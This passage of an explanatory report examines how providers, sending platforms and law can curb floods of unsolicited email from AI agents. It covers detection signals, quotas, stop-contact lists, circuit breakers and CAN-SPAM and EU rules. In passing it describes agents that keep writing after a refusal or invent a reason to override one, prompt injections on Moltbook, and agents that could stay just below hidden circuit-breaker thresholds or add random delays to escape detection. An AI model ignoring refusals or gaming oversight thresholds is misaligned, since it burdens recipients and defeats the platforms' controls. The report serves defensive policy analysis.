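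Payment controls also don't reduce *j*, the benefit a saboteur gets from wasting an agent's attention. For example, a supplier that floods a customer's agent to protect a contract collects its money through an ordinary-looking invoice.

### Spotting a campaign when every email is different

Older filters could recognise a campaign because thousands of emails shared the same sentences or links. An agent can write 10,000 pitches that have hardly a phrase in common, each based on the recipient's own work. A provider that sees all 10,000 still has other evidence:

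- **Behaviour:** The senders write almost entirely to strangers, rarely get replies, or carry on after a refusal.
- **Timing:** Hundreds of new accounts start writing in the same hour, or all follow up after exactly three days.
- **Operator:** The agents' credentials or billing details lead back to one person.
- **Payment route:** Offers from apparently unrelated sellers all ask for money to go to the same account.

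Levchenko and colleagues used this kind of evidence to show that many shops selling imitation goods under different names belonged to one business. The shops used the same email templates and order number formats, and mostly the same bank.

A sender can hide each of these signs. Adding random delays is easy and nearly free, but renting credentials costs more, and opening separate merchant accounts may take weeks. The payment route may therefore be the hardest sign to hide, but a mail provider usually can't see it without help from payment firms.

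Similar timing doesn't prove that anyone planned a campaign. Reid and colleagues note that agents can reach the same decision at the same time because they respond to the same signals, especially if they run on the same model. Some of the iLands emails to Jeff Sebo arrived within half an hour of each other, according to Koebler, though iLands found no human coordination. A provider could reasonably slow such a burst, since the recipient has to deal with it whether or not anyone planned it, but should have more evidence before banning the senders for fraud.

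Users' spam reports may become less reliable when agents read the mail. If most inboxes run on a few models, one model's mistake could produce thousands of reports against an honest sender. A competitor could also file false reports. For a company that sends 5,000 emails a day, 15 reports are enough to reach Google's 0.3% limit, so providers would have to give little weight to reports from new or connected accounts.

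### Duties of the platform that sends

The sending platform can act earlier than any recipient because it knows which agents it hosts and who runs them. Google's *Email sender guidelines* already make mail services responsible for what their customers send. Google tells them to provide an address for complaints and to immediately remove any customer who sends spam. Platforms for agents need further controls, because much of the burden can come from agents that each behave politely.

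The first is a combined limit for all the platform's agents. For example, a limit of one unsolicited email per recipient per week would have cut Sebo's 40 emails to one. The platform also needs a limit for each operator, or someone could create more agents to get a larger share of the combined limit.

To apply the limit, the platform can have an agent reserve a recipient before writing to them. If another agent has already reserved that person, the platform refuses the request before the second agent uses tokens on research. This removes duplicate approaches even when their wording differs, but a fast agent with a poor offer can shut out a slower one with a good offer. The platform could instead collect requests for a day and choose one at random, or send the recipient a single list of short offers.

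A platform also needs a stop-contact list that covers every agent, including those users create later. The software that sends the mail should check this list, because a model may lose track of a refusal or generate a reason to override it. An unsubscribe link may not be enough unless it covers the whole platform, as the one on iLands can. Google's one-click rule lets a sender remove someone from only the mailing list that sent the message, so if a platform treated each agent as a separate list, all the other agents could still email that person.

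A list shared between platforms would protect people better, but it could also help spammers find working addresses. In 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission advised against a national do-not-email registry partly for this reason and recommended better authentication first.

Reid and colleagues explain that platforms can't leave restraint to individual operators, because agents that hold back from using a shared resource lose out to those that take more. They therefore recommend that platforms enforce prices, quotas or rationing, and use automatic circuit breakers to slow or stop activity when the total gets too high. Their examples include computing credits and water, but recipients' attention has the same problem. Their framework organises existing research, and they don't test how well these controls would work against a flood.

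One of its examples is a risk assessment of Moltbook that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours, 60 of which were duplicate posts from one actor. A check for duplicates could have removed most of those 60, but the other posts would have needed different defences.

### Controls that don't exist yet

These measures work when one company runs the platform or several companies agree on common rules, but nobody can impose them on every agent on the open internet. Reid and colleagues list several controls that were still missing in August 2026.

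| Control | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Credentials that any agent's counterpart can check | A widely trusted issuer, and a reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been cancelled |
| Reputation that follows an agent between platforms | A working system that resists Sybil attacks and encourages people to report bad experiences |
| An emergency stop across platforms | An agreed procedure, and clear legal protection for whoever triggers it |
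| Monitoring of agents across the open internet | A place from which to observe them, and an organisation to do it |

The framework's model for credentials is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections almost universal. Nobody has set up an equivalent for agents. AgentValve and Anduin, which appeared after the framework, propose reputation systems that resist fake accounts, but neither has become a common system across platforms.

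The missing emergency stop would matter in an attack like Microsoft's relay experiment. If the message had passed between agents on five platforms, each company could have stopped only the copies on its own platform.

### What anti-spam law requires

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets businesses send commercial email without asking first. The email must have truthful sender information and an honest subject line, be labelled as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out, while Google and Yahoo allow two days. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. The FTC, other authorities and internet providers can enforce the Act, but ordinary recipients can't sue under it.

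The European Union's ePrivacy Directive is stricter and generally requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email. An exception lets a business email existing customers about similar products if they can easily refuse. Member states have more freedom to set the rules for email to companies. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people the right to stop a business from using their personal data for direct marketing, and this would include using it in an agent's research for a tailored pitch.

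An agent would therefore usually need consent to offer a $20 report to a stranger who is a private person in the EU. In the United States, it could send the offer if it followed the Act's rules. An agent that only asks a philosopher about consciousness probably isn't sending commercial email at all. Opt-outs under the US law apply to a particular sender, so if 40 people each run one agent, a recipient may have to opt out 40 times unless the law treats the platform as the sender.

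Both laws put these duties on people and companies, so an operator can't avoid them by saying software wrote the email. But it may be hard to decide who is responsible when the operator told an agent only to earn money and the agent chose the recipients. The US law exempts companies that only carry messages to addresses someone else selected. A platform might claim this exemption by treating the agent's choices as the operator's. A regulator could answer that no person selected the addresses, and that the platform supplied the tools that selected them.

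It is unclear whether any regulator has enforced either law against the operator of an autonomous agent. Even a successful case would mainly affect operators the authorities can identify and reach. Rules written for email may also not cover offers that agents exchange inside a marketplace.

### When the gatekeeper has its own agents

Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024, so a change to its filter can decide whether a business reaches much of its market. Google doesn't accept requests from mail services for guaranteed delivery. It also develops AI agents. A provider in that position could let its own agents through and treat a rival's as spam, while claiming to protect users. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because providers keep much of their filtering secret. Yahoo, for example, won't say how many messages make someone a bulk sender.

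A platform's security and competitive reasons for blocking an agent can be hard to separate. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's website for users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose their own agent and that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements. Amazon also offers its own AI shopping tools. A website has good reason to want agents to identify themselves, but an agent that does so is easier for a competitor to block.

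Without the gatekeepers, however, each recipient would face the flood alone, with much less evidence about who is sending it. Some secrecy is also necessary. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact levels that trigger a circuit breaker, because agents could otherwise stay just below them.

Providers can still publish the basic requirements, apply them to their own agents, and tell rejected senders what went wrong. Google and Yahoo already return error codes with reasons. An outside auditor could check for favouritism by sending matched, harmless offers from the provider's agents and from rivals' agents, then comparing how many arrive. Recipients should also be able to overrule the filter for senders they want to hear from.

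Competition law offers limited protection. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids designated gatekeepers from ranking their own services above rivals' services, but in 2023 the European Commission decided not to designate Gmail, although it was large enough to qualify. Competition between mail providers helps recipients more than senders, because a recipient who keeps missing useful offers can switch providers, while a seller's agent has to get past the filter at whichever provider its customers use.
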